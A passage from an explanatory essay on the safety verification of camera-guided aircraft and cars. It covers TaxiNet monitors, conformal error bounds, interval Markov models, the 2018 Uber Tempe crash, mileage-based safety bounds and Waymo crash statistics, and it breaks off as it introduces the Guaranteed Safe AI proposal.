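The third step works backwards in time and reuses the stored commands, so the simulator doesn't have to redraw the same scene for every path through it. The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, whereas simulating a separate run from every state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

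The unsafe set was unusually large near one spot, where the network mistook a side marking for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the runway. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on course. At night, the marking was too dark to cause this error, but at other positions the aircraft failed only at night because the centre line was hard to see. Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to find the marking failure once. The unsafe set was also larger to the right of the centre line, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from there.

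Unlike the Markov chain, this analysis assumes that each state has exactly one image, so the network makes the same error every time the aircraft returns to that state. It also keeps the time of day fixed. The method is therefore good at finding errors caused by the aircraft's location, but it can't rule out failures in other light or weather. Even for the chosen time of day, the result is an approximation because the simulator supplied images only at the grid points.

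### A monitor that allows for any error

In a second 2023 paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues made no assumption about how often the network is wrong. They calculated which sequences of the network's outputs would keep the aircraft safe and turned the result into a monitor. As long as the outputs follow one of these sequences, the modelled aircraft can't leave the taxiway or exceed the heading limit. If they don't, the system aborts.

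The simplest version has three position bands instead of five. Suppose the aircraft starts centred and straight, and a wrong report makes it turn right. It is now in the right-hand band and heading right, so going straight would take it off the taxiway and another right turn would break the heading limit. The monitor therefore accepts the next report only if that report would make the controller turn left. PRISM confirmed that, with this monitor, the modelled aircraft never breaks either safety requirement.

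However, the system often aborts. With the error probabilities published for this version, the chance that it aborts by the second image is about 8 per cent. That chance approaches 100 per cent as runs get longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network.

The guarantee also depends heavily on the model of motion. The monitor never receives the aircraft's true position, so it calculates it from the starting position and the command that follows from each report. It has one state for each safe combination of position and heading that the aircraft can reach, which gives seven states, or 301 with 101 position bands. This works only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts, and an aircraft that did so could follow the centre line without a camera. A gust of wind or uneven braking would make the calculated position wrong, and the design has no way to correct it.

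The same calculation also produces requirements for the network that don't depend on tracking the aircraft. For each true state, it lists the reports that are safe, including some that are wrong. For example, if the aircraft is right of the line and heading right, TaxiNet can safely report it as centred and heading right, because the controller still turns left. Developers can test single images against these lists, and Păsăreanu and colleagues say their industry partner is using them to help set the network's requirements.

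## A camera-guided car in surroundings the model was not built for

TaxiNet's error table came from one collection of images. When Watson and colleagues split that collection into bright and dark images, the calculated risk differed by a factor of 18. A guarantee for a new place therefore requires error estimates with a margin, and a way to check whether the margin is large enough there. Two recent approaches use the same small test problem. One bounds the perception error and passes the bound to a reachability tool. The other puts a range around each probability in the error table and tests the ranges with data from the new place.

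The test problem is the mountain car, a standard exercise for learning algorithms. A simulated car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. With position p, velocity v and an engine command u between −1 and 1, each step changes

- p to p + v
- v to v + 0.0015u − 0.0025·cos(3p).

The car's engine adds at most 0.0015 to its velocity per step, while gravity subtracts up to 0.0025 on the steepest slope, so the car must first back up the left hill to gain momentum. It starts at rest between −0.55 and −0.45, and the goal is at 0.45. Earlier work had verified a small neural controller that gets the car there when given the car's exact position. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) replaced the exact position with a second network's estimate from a grey image of 400 by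 600 pixels. The controller still receives the true velocity, which a single image doesn't show.

### The 95th smallest of 99 errors

Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set a limit on the next one. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 perception errors and want a limit that the next error has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. They sort the recorded errors and take the 95th smallest.

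This works because the new error and the 99 old ones make 100 errors in total, and if nothing distinguishes the new error from the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest of the old errors only if its rank is 96 or higher, which has a 5 in 100 chance. In general, with N old errors and an allowed miss probability α, the limit is the old error with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a 95 per cent target, engineers need at least 19 old errors, because with fewer the formula gives a rank above N.

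The errors can follow any distribution, provided the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this condition. The 95 per cent is an average over possible data sets, like the expected coverage for the industrial robot. For a particular set of 99 errors, the true figure is often about two percentage points higher or lower.

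Errors from consecutive images in a single run do not meet the requirement, so Waite and colleagues treat each run as one observation and record its largest error. With 99 runs, there is at least a 95 per cent probability that no error in a new run exceeds the 95th smallest of these maxima. The errors within a run may depend on each other to any degree, so this method avoids the independence assumption in TaxiNet's Markov chain.

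Engineers could instead calculate a separate limit for each of the 90 steps in a run. To keep the total miss probability at 5 per cent, they would have to keep the miss probability at each step to 0.056 per cent, which requires at least 1,799 runs.

### Limits that depend on where the car is

One limit for the whole track has to allow for the worst place on it. Waite and colleagues had trained the position network on images with varying contrast, but they tested it on blurred ones. The blur caused large errors at some positions and small ones at others. They therefore gave each part of the track its own limit:

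1. An optimisation algorithm uses 500 runs to divide the track into up to seven regions. It favours tight limits in places where the car spends a lot of time and in the early part of a run, because uncertainty that enters early grows in every later step.
2. For each region, the software records the largest error in each of 1,500 other runs while the car was in that region, and applies conformal prediction to these maxima.
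3. The regions share the allowed miss probability. With seven regions and 5 per cent in total, each gets about 0.7 per cent, and the chance of a miss anywhere is at most the sum.
4. Verisig, the tool from the racing car study, computes the reachable sets of a car whose reported position may be wrong by up to the limit for its current region.

Because the regions share the 5 per cent, the limit for a region that all 1,500 runs pass through is the 10th largest maximum error. For a single region covering the whole track, it would be the 75th largest, so dividing the track helps only if the errors differ enough from place to place.

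The final step is an ordinary worst-case proof that the car stays inside the reachable sets if every error in a run stays within its limit. The errors all stay within their limits with a probability of at least 95 per cent, so the car stays inside the sets with at least that probability. An error may exceed its limit in up to one run in 20, and the proof does not apply to those runs.

The track is 1.8 units long. The table shows how wide the reachable set became at its widest, for cars starting between −0.51 and −0.49:

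| Limits on the perception error | Widest reachable set |
|---|---|
| One limit for the whole track | 0.939 |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 |
| Limits that vary with time | 0.225 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |

The time-varying limits come from an earlier conformal method, which Waite and colleagues used as their baseline. Limits that vary with position work better here because different runs reach the same place at different times.

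Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, also compared their method with a baseline tuned on 200 runs instead of 100. The extra runs reduced the baseline's widest set from 0.225 to 0.177, which shrank the method's advantage. Summed over all 90 steps, the widths were 4.36 with seven regions and 5.51 with the baseline, a reduction of 21 per cent. The calculation with seven regions took 256 hours instead of 48, because Verisig has to follow both cases whenever a reachable set crosses the border between two regions. In 2,000 test runs, the errors stayed within the limits 95.2 per cent of the time with seven regions and 94.2 per cent with the baseline, both close to the target.

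On a simulated racing car with a laser sensor, the method made little difference. The best total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 square metres, compared with 2.469 for the baseline, and the guaranteed distance from the walls rose from 20 to 21 centimetres. Most of the computing time went on the steering. The car always steers fully left or fully right, so Verisig has to follow both commands whenever the sign of the estimated error is uncertain. Geng and colleagues therefore merge similar cases once the number of cases passes a cap. With a cap of 100, the calculation took 109 hours and still guaranteed 21 centimetres, while with a cap of 25 it took 49 hours but guaranteed only 9 centimetres.

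The 95 per cent is also an average over starting positions. If all the misses came from one fifth of the starting range, a quarter of the runs that start there could exceed the limits.

### When the controller changes the data

Both papers present the blur as a distribution shift, which it is for the network, because its training images were not blurred. But the limits come from runs with the same blur as the test runs, so the guarantee holds despite the change between training and calibration, but would not hold if the blur became heavier after calibration.

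A closed loop can violate exchangeability even if the camera, the network and the lighting stay the same. Suppose the network misreads 20 per cent of the images from one stretch of track and 1 per cent elsewhere. A car that spends a tenth of its time on the bad stretch gets 2.9 per cent of its positions wrong. A different controller that keeps the car there half the time raises this to 10.5 per cent. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, call this control-based shift and distinguish it from deployment shift, in which the error rate at a given position changes, for example because of different lighting.

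Waite and colleagues avoid control-based shift by recording every run with the controller they want to verify, and leave other controllers to future work. Separate limits for each region would not fully solve the problem, because a car that stays longer in a region takes more images there, which makes its largest error likely to be bigger.

The problem becomes circular if engineers use the limits to improve the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a car whose safety distance from a pedestrian is based on recorded pedestrian behaviour. Changing that distance changes how the car drives, so pedestrians react differently and the recordings no longer match their behaviour. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) looks for a margin that remains valid after everyone has reacted to it.

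Researchers have several other ways to deal with a shift:

- **Reweighting.** If a tenth of the calibration runs took place at night but half of the future ones will, each night run can count five times as much. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the weights are hard to work out for high-dimensional data, which includes camera images.
- **A wider limit.** If the shift can change the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, engineers can aim for 98 per cent and still get 95. With 99 errors, they take the 98th smallest. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) uses a robust method of this kind to allow for differences between real surroundings and those produced by a generative model. The size of the permitted shift is an assumption, like the bound δ for the water tank.
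- **A fresh test.** Engineers can finish the controller first and then test it on new runs from the place of deployment, as *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) proposes. The calculation for the 300 braking tests then applies to these runs.

Scarbro and Mangal instead estimate a separate error rate for each state. A new controller changes how often the car visits a state but not how often the network is wrong there. They put a confidence interval around each rate and use the intervals in a shield, a program that blocks actions that might be unsafe given all the network's outputs so far. The version with a guarantee is too slow for their largest models.

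### Ranges around every probability

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin) also uses intervals, but applies them before deployment. It represents the car as an interval Markov decision process. Unlike TaxiNet's Markov chain, this model uses a range for each probability instead of a single number, and it can include several possible next states without giving their probabilities.

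The mountain car model must leave some next states unspecified because the software divides position and velocity into 1,008 cells, and two cars in the same cell can receive the same command but end up in different cells. To get the probability ranges, the team placed the car in each cell 100 times, added random noise to the image and sorted the network's errors into 11 bins. If 90 of 100 errors fall into the middle bin, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of an error in that bin runs from 82 to 95 per cent.

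PRISM, the model checker from the TaxiNet study, then computes the worst-case probability of failure. At every step, it uses the next cell and the probabilities, within their ranges, that make failure most likely. Suppose a car fails if the network is wrong twice in a row. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the chance of failure is 1 per cent. If the range allows an error rate of up to 18 per cent, the worst-case chance is about 3 per cent.

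The ranges only partly solve the problem of errors that last for several images. The worst case covers these errors as long as the chance of an error right after another error stays within the range. Every image in the experiments had fresh random noise, so the data contained no lasting errors like those caused by the aircraft's shadow.

### Testing the ranges in a new place

To check whether the model still applies in new surroundings, the team collects new runs there and calculates the probability that the true error rates lie within the old ranges. This Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, which describes what one believes about the error rates before seeing the new data, and updates it with the new counts.

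For example, the range for correct estimates might be 82 to 95 per cent, with a prior that treats every rate as equally likely. If the network is right on 88 of 100 new images, the probability that the true rate lies in that range is about 92 per cent. The probability falls to about 0.1 per cent if the network is right on only 70. There is no simple formula for 11 possible outcomes, so the software draws many random sets of error rates that are plausible given the data and counts how many fit all the ranges.

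The final guarantee involves three numbers:

- α is the chance that the original data were misleading and the ranges miss the true probabilities in the original surroundings. Engineers choose α, and a smaller value makes the ranges wider.
- β is the worst-case chance that a run fails, if the true probabilities lie within the ranges.
- γ is the chance, given the new data, that the true probabilities in the new surroundings lie outside the ranges.

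In the original surroundings, engineers can have confidence 1 − α that at least a fraction 1 − β of runs will succeed. In the new surroundings, the confidence is 1 − γ, and α only determines the width of the ranges.

The guarantee nests one probability inside another. If β is 10 per cent and γ is 30 per cent, engineers can be 70 per cent sure that at least 90 per cent of runs will succeed. β covers the risk that an individual run fails, and γ covers the risk that the model as a whole is wrong for the new place, which would leave the 90 per cent bound unsupported for every run there.

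### What the prior adds

The prior makes it possible to calculate a probability from any amount of data, but with little data the result depends heavily on the prior. With no new images, the probability in the two-outcome example is 13 per cent, which is the width of the range.

With 11 outcomes, a prior that treats all combinations of their probabilities as equally likely has the same effect as having already seen one image with each outcome. In an example from Peper and colleagues, 28 new images from one cell produce only four of the 11 outcomes. After the update, the other seven still have an expected combined share of 7 in 39, or 18 per cent. An accurate network can therefore appear not to fit its own model until each cell has many new images. A prior based on the original data would need fewer images, but it would assume much of the similarity that the test is supposed to establish.

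### Familiar and shifted surroundings

Peper and colleagues tested the validation step mainly on a simpler synthetic task without images. An agent that knows a waypoint's position only roughly has to get within 2 units of it in 100 steps without hitting a barrier. To simulate shifted surroundings, the team added a constant error to the estimated position. In the original surroundings, the model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58 per cent.

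| Surroundings | Successful runs | Confidence that the ranges fit (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, four data sets | 100% | 65 to 78% |
| Shifted, ten data sets | 2.5 to 50.5% | 0% |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were severe. The team left out milder shifts because it was unsure whether they were inside or outside the model, though engineers would most need an answer in those cases. The guarantee for familiar surroundings was also weak. The agent succeeded every time, but the guarantee gave at most 78 per cent confidence that its success rate was at least 58 per cent.

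For the mountain car, the paper gives results only for familiar surroundings. The model guaranteed a 99.91 per cent chance of reaching the goal from two starting states, at positions 0.2 and 0.3. In both, the car was already moving towards the goal at or near top speed and needed only about three or four more steps. These figures do not cover the difficult part of the task, which is gaining enough momentum from the bottom of the valley.

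Another weakness of the confidence figures is that they treat each cell separately, while the guarantee requires all the ranges to hold at once. The software calculates a confidence for each cell and reports the median, so up to half of the cells may fit worse than the reported figure. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with few new images would otherwise dominate the result. But even if 100 cells each fit with 99 per cent probability, independently of each other, the chance that all of them fit is only 37 per cent. The same problem affects α, which the published algorithm divides among the possible errors within a cell but not among the cells.

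### Emergency braking with widened ranges

Cleaveland and colleagues tested their conservative perception models on a car that brakes when a network detects an obstacle. They widen their intervals to allow for differences within a cell and divide the allowed error among all the cells.

In a synthetic test by Cleaveland and colleagues, the detection probability is 62 per cent at 30 metres and 38 per cent at 40 metres. Suppose one cell covers this whole range and the network detects the obstacle in 500 of 1,000 images. The 95 per cent confidence interval is then 47 to 53 per cent, which excludes the true probability at both ends of the cell. To correct for this, they fit a smooth logistic regression curve to all the data and measure how much it changes within the cell, here about 24 percentage points. They widen the interval by that amount on both sides, to between 22 and 78 per cent, which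 covers the true values.

The resulting model provably gives a correct range for the risk with high probability, provided the true detection rate varies no more within a cell than the curve does. The data cannot fully confirm this assumption, because a smooth curve may miss a narrow dip in the detection rate, for example at a distance where a reflection hides the obstacle.

The team also tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and a parked Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They drove towards it 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second, which gave 181,000 labelled images for the model. In another 500 runs, the car started 50 metres away at 20 metres per second with the braking system active. It crashed in 330 of them, so the true chance of avoiding a crash is between 30 and 38 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

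| Method | Did its range contain the true chance? |
|---|---|
| Single estimates without intervals | Never |
| Confidence intervals only | Only with small cells |
| Widened intervals | With every cell size tested |

This is also a test of control-based shift, since the car drove very differently in the two sets of runs. The model still worked because it uses a separate detection rate for each distance. However, the confidence intervals treat the images as independent, although each run supplied about 360 of them. At 6 metres per second, a 5-metre cell contains about nine images from each run. If all nine always gave the same detection result, the correct interval would be about three times as wide. The extra widening may have hidden this problem.

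### Valid models and useful ones

Wider ranges are more likely to contain the truth, but they also allow worse behaviour. In the example with 90 correct estimates out of 100, reducing α from 5 to 1 per cent widens the range to between 80 and 96 per cent and raises the worst-case chance of two errors in a row from about 3 to about 4 per cent. After 88 correct estimates out of 100, the same reduction raises the probability that the new surroundings fit from 92 to 98 per cent. Peper and colleagues found the same pattern in both their case studies.

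The size of the cells also affects the guarantee. Larger cells contain more images, which narrows the confidence intervals, but the error rate varies more within them, so Cleaveland and colleagues have to widen the intervals further. Larger cells also make the car's motion less certain. In one test of the waypoint task, reducing the cell width from one unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed success rate from 3.6 to 99.98 per cent, but lowered the confidence that the ranges fit, from 46 to 41 per cent.

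More data from the original surroundings can make a model harder to transfer, because it narrows the model's ranges. With 9,000 correct estimates out of 10,000, the range is only 89.4 to 90.6 per cent. A network that is right 89 per cent of the time in the new place falls outside the model, although the car may be just as safe. Engineers could widen the ranges and check whether β is still acceptable. They could also build a new model from data from the new place, but for the mountain car this would take another 100,800 labelled images, 100 for each cell.

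### Changes after validation

The confidence 1 − γ applies only to the surroundings in which the engineers collected the new data. If snow falls or dirt builds up on the lens after a validation in June, the error rates may move outside the ranges, and no calculation on the June data can detect the change. A better prior would not help, because the prior describes beliefs about the error rates in June.

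Some conformal methods adjust their limits during operation, widening them after a miss and tightening them after a series of successes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments* points out that such methods may guarantee only an average miss rate over time. An average of 5 per cent over 20 hours would allow a full hour in which every limit is wrong. These methods also require the size of each error. Engineers can calculate it in a simulator or on a test track with extra instruments, where they know the car's true position. A car that relies on its camera to find its position can't do this on the road unless another sensor measures its position independently.

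## The 2018 Tempe crash and what miles driven can show

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if needed. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from data the car had recorded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

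### The last six seconds

The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Its software combined data from a LiDAR, radars and cameras. It assigned each object to a class (vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other") and predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of driving along that lane. These were the classes and paths for the woman:

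| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
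| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the class changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would, rather than cross the road.

The software also did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a marked crossing. It could still have predicted her path from her speed and direction, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

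The software planned to steer around her on the right 1.5 seconds before impact. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later there was no longer room. Avoiding her now required braking beyond Uber's limits, which were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and an increase in deceleration of 5 m/s² per second. In such an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the delay began.

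When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits. Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Tempe police found that the car could brake at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road. At that rate, the stopping formula from the first section, v²/(2b), gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres from 44 mph. Under Uber's limits the car needed about 41 metres, because the braking took 1.4 seconds to build up. According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. These distances are estimates from the NTSB's data, not findings of its investigation, but they suggest that full braking at that moment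 would at least have made the impact much slower.

### The operator and the company

The Volvo's own emergency braking system might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's pedestrian detection worked only up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed at the time.

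That left the operator to intervene. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react.

Uber had made such inattention more likely. Five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras facing the operators. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

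The sensors worked, and the car tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact, but the perception system failed to classify her consistently. The predictive model then turned the wrong classes into wrong paths because it assumed that an object with a new class had no history and that people cross only at crossings. The fallback failed because of the delay, the braking limits, the disabled Volvo system and the distracted operator.

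The prediction failure seems the most avoidable of these. Someone who has walked steadily across two lanes will probably continue into the third, whether the software classifies her as a pedestrian or a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, left Volvo's system on and put a second operator back in the car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Since perception and prediction had both changed, the simulation doesn't show which change was necessary.

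### When a monitor could have raised an alarm

The NTSB did not consider whether a runtime monitor, which compares predicted with observed motion, would have helped. The analysis below is based on the NTSB's timeline.

The woman's recorded positions and the widths of the lanes imply that she was walking at about 1.6 metres per second. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the software predicted that she would stay still. About 0.6 seconds later, she was a metre away from the predicted position. A monitor with a tolerance of one metre could therefore have raised an alarm about 4.6 seconds before impact, when the car was almost 90 metres away. Even if the monitor had waited another second to rule out a sensor error, the car could have stopped within Uber's limits.

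The monitor would have needed its own record of positions. If it had relied on the software's tracks, it would have had to start again each time the software reclassified the object, which happened several times within about a second.

What the car should have done after the alarm is less clear. The alarm would have shown that the prediction was wrong, but not that the woman was about to enter the car's lane. Software often misjudges objects on a busy street, and a car that brakes hard every time endangers the traffic behind it. Uber added the delay because of this same problem. An early alarm allows a milder response, such as slowing down a little and alerting the operator, who would have had about 3.5 seconds before full braking became necessary. One crash can't show how often such a monitor would raise false alarms on ordinary drives.

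### The zero-failure bound

Uber's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times before the crash, or about 560,000 miles in total. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving the fleet, none of them fatal. How much evidence of safety does a record like this provide?

Suppose deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This chance is 5 per cent when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If r were higher than 3/n, a clean record would therefore have a chance of less than 5 per cent. After n miles without a death, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below

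3/n.

For Uber's 560,000 miles, the bound is 536 deaths per 100 million miles. American drivers cause about 1.09, so the record was compatible with a death rate almost 500 times as high as theirs.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive 3/0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do this. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

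Measuring the rate precisely takes much longer. The uncertainty of a count is roughly its square root, so estimating a rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, or driving 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test drives alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before self-driving cars go on sale. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, adds that the comparison is valid only if the cars meet the same conditions as human drivers, equally often.

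The calculation ignores everything engineers know about a car apart from its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had revisited the problem argues that it is more realistic to ask how much the miles driven add to the confidence engineers already had.

Suppose a fleet's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice it. Engineers who were 90 per cent sure of the lower rate beforehand would be 96 per cent sure after 50 million miles without a death, while engineers who started at 50 per cent would be 74 per cent sure. Their final confidence therefore depends heavily on evidence from before the drive, such as proofs and tests of components.

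### Software that has to be safer than a car

Aircraft software must meet much stricter requirements. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli wrote *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* at NASA. They considered a typical requirement that the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight be at most one in a billion, which allows an average of one failure per ten billion hours. At that rate, ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would take about 114 years. Human drivers, by contrast, cause about one death per three million hours of driving, assuming an average of 30 mph, and a large fleet of cars can drive that many hours.

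Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, and extrapolate the trend. They fitted such a trend to data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent after six fixes. According to the trend, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

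The other shortcut is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the majority decides, the system fails only if at least two versions fail together. This is extremely rare if each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the failures were independent. If versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail together once in ten million hours, the system is hundreds of times less reliable than it would be with independent failures, but a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure.

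The same objection applies to a self-driving car with a human fallback. The NTSB cites research showing that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails, so making the software more reliable can make the operator less reliable. If the software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles and the operator misses one error in 100, we therefore can't simply multiply the two rates and expect one accident in a million miles.

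### The record of a driverless fleet

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, the most established American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is just short of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only to a fleet that has been in no fatal crashes. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. It compares more frequent kinds of crash instead:

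| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 |

The difference is too large to be chance, even with only three events. The 95 per cent confidence interval for a count of three goes up to nearly nine, only 15 per cent of 58. The advantage varies with the type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent rarer than expected, while rear-end injury crashes were 48 per cent rarer.

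The expected numbers depend on which human drivers are used for comparison. Waymo starts with police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location makes a large difference, because the human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

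The method also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a crash involving a robotaxi usually adds only one to the fleet's count. Comparing human crashes per mile with crashed robotaxis per mile would therefore make the robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

Another adjustment favours Waymo by raising the human crash rate to account for the assumed 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The figures for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployment are not corrected in this way. The method also doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show how the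 cars compare with a sober, attentive driver.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, describes the method and covers the first 56.7 million miles. The larger figures use the same method but come from the company's website.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Operators of driverless cars must report even trivial contacts, so the IIHS first judged which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per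 cent lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

The IIHS result supports Waymo's main claim, but it has its own bias. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slow streets tend to be less severe. Other companies don't have to publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

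### New software, new cities and rare events

Waymo's total combines many versions of its software. This is reasonable for measuring the fleet's past effect on road safety, but the next version may behave differently. A new version that caused serious crashes five times as often as the fleet has so far would still have a 58 per cent chance of driving ten million miles without one. Minor crashes reveal a problem sooner because they are more frequent, but a new fault may cause only severe ones. Waymo therefore approves each version through separate tests and a written safety case, and uses the crash record to check afterwards whether that process works.

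Moving to a new city is a distribution shift, and a fleet starts with no safety record there. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, which the company's website lists as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have had a 15 per cent chance of having none. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but 4 per cent above it in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively few miles. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

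When failures are rare, the result also depends on what counts as a failure. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas after a car threw him into a robotaxi in the opposite lane. Waymo's statistics include crashes regardless of fault, so this would count as a fatal crash for its fleet. Someone who counts only deaths that the software could have prevented might leave it out. If a bound is based on zero deaths, counting one such death adds 160 million miles to the required distance.

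Crash counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that the US road safety regulator began an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus that was letting children off.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across the city, and groups of Waymo's cars stood still at intersections. The zero-failure bound assumes every mile is an independent trial, but these cars shared the same software and met the same unusual situation on the same day. More cars would have provided little extra evidence about how the software handles power cuts.

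## The proposal to guarantee the safety of general AI with a world model

Test runs and crash records can bound a system's failure rate only in conditions like those already encountered. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to how developers check the most capable AI systems, which is mainly by testing them and asking outsiders to provoke bad behaviour. The paper proposes proving such systems safe relative to a model of the world, much as engineers prove a braking rule safe relative to a model of a car. Its 17 authors include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Its examples include household robots, medical diagnosis, DNA synthesis and the climate.

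The proposal has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. It is a formal model that covers every effect relevant to safety.
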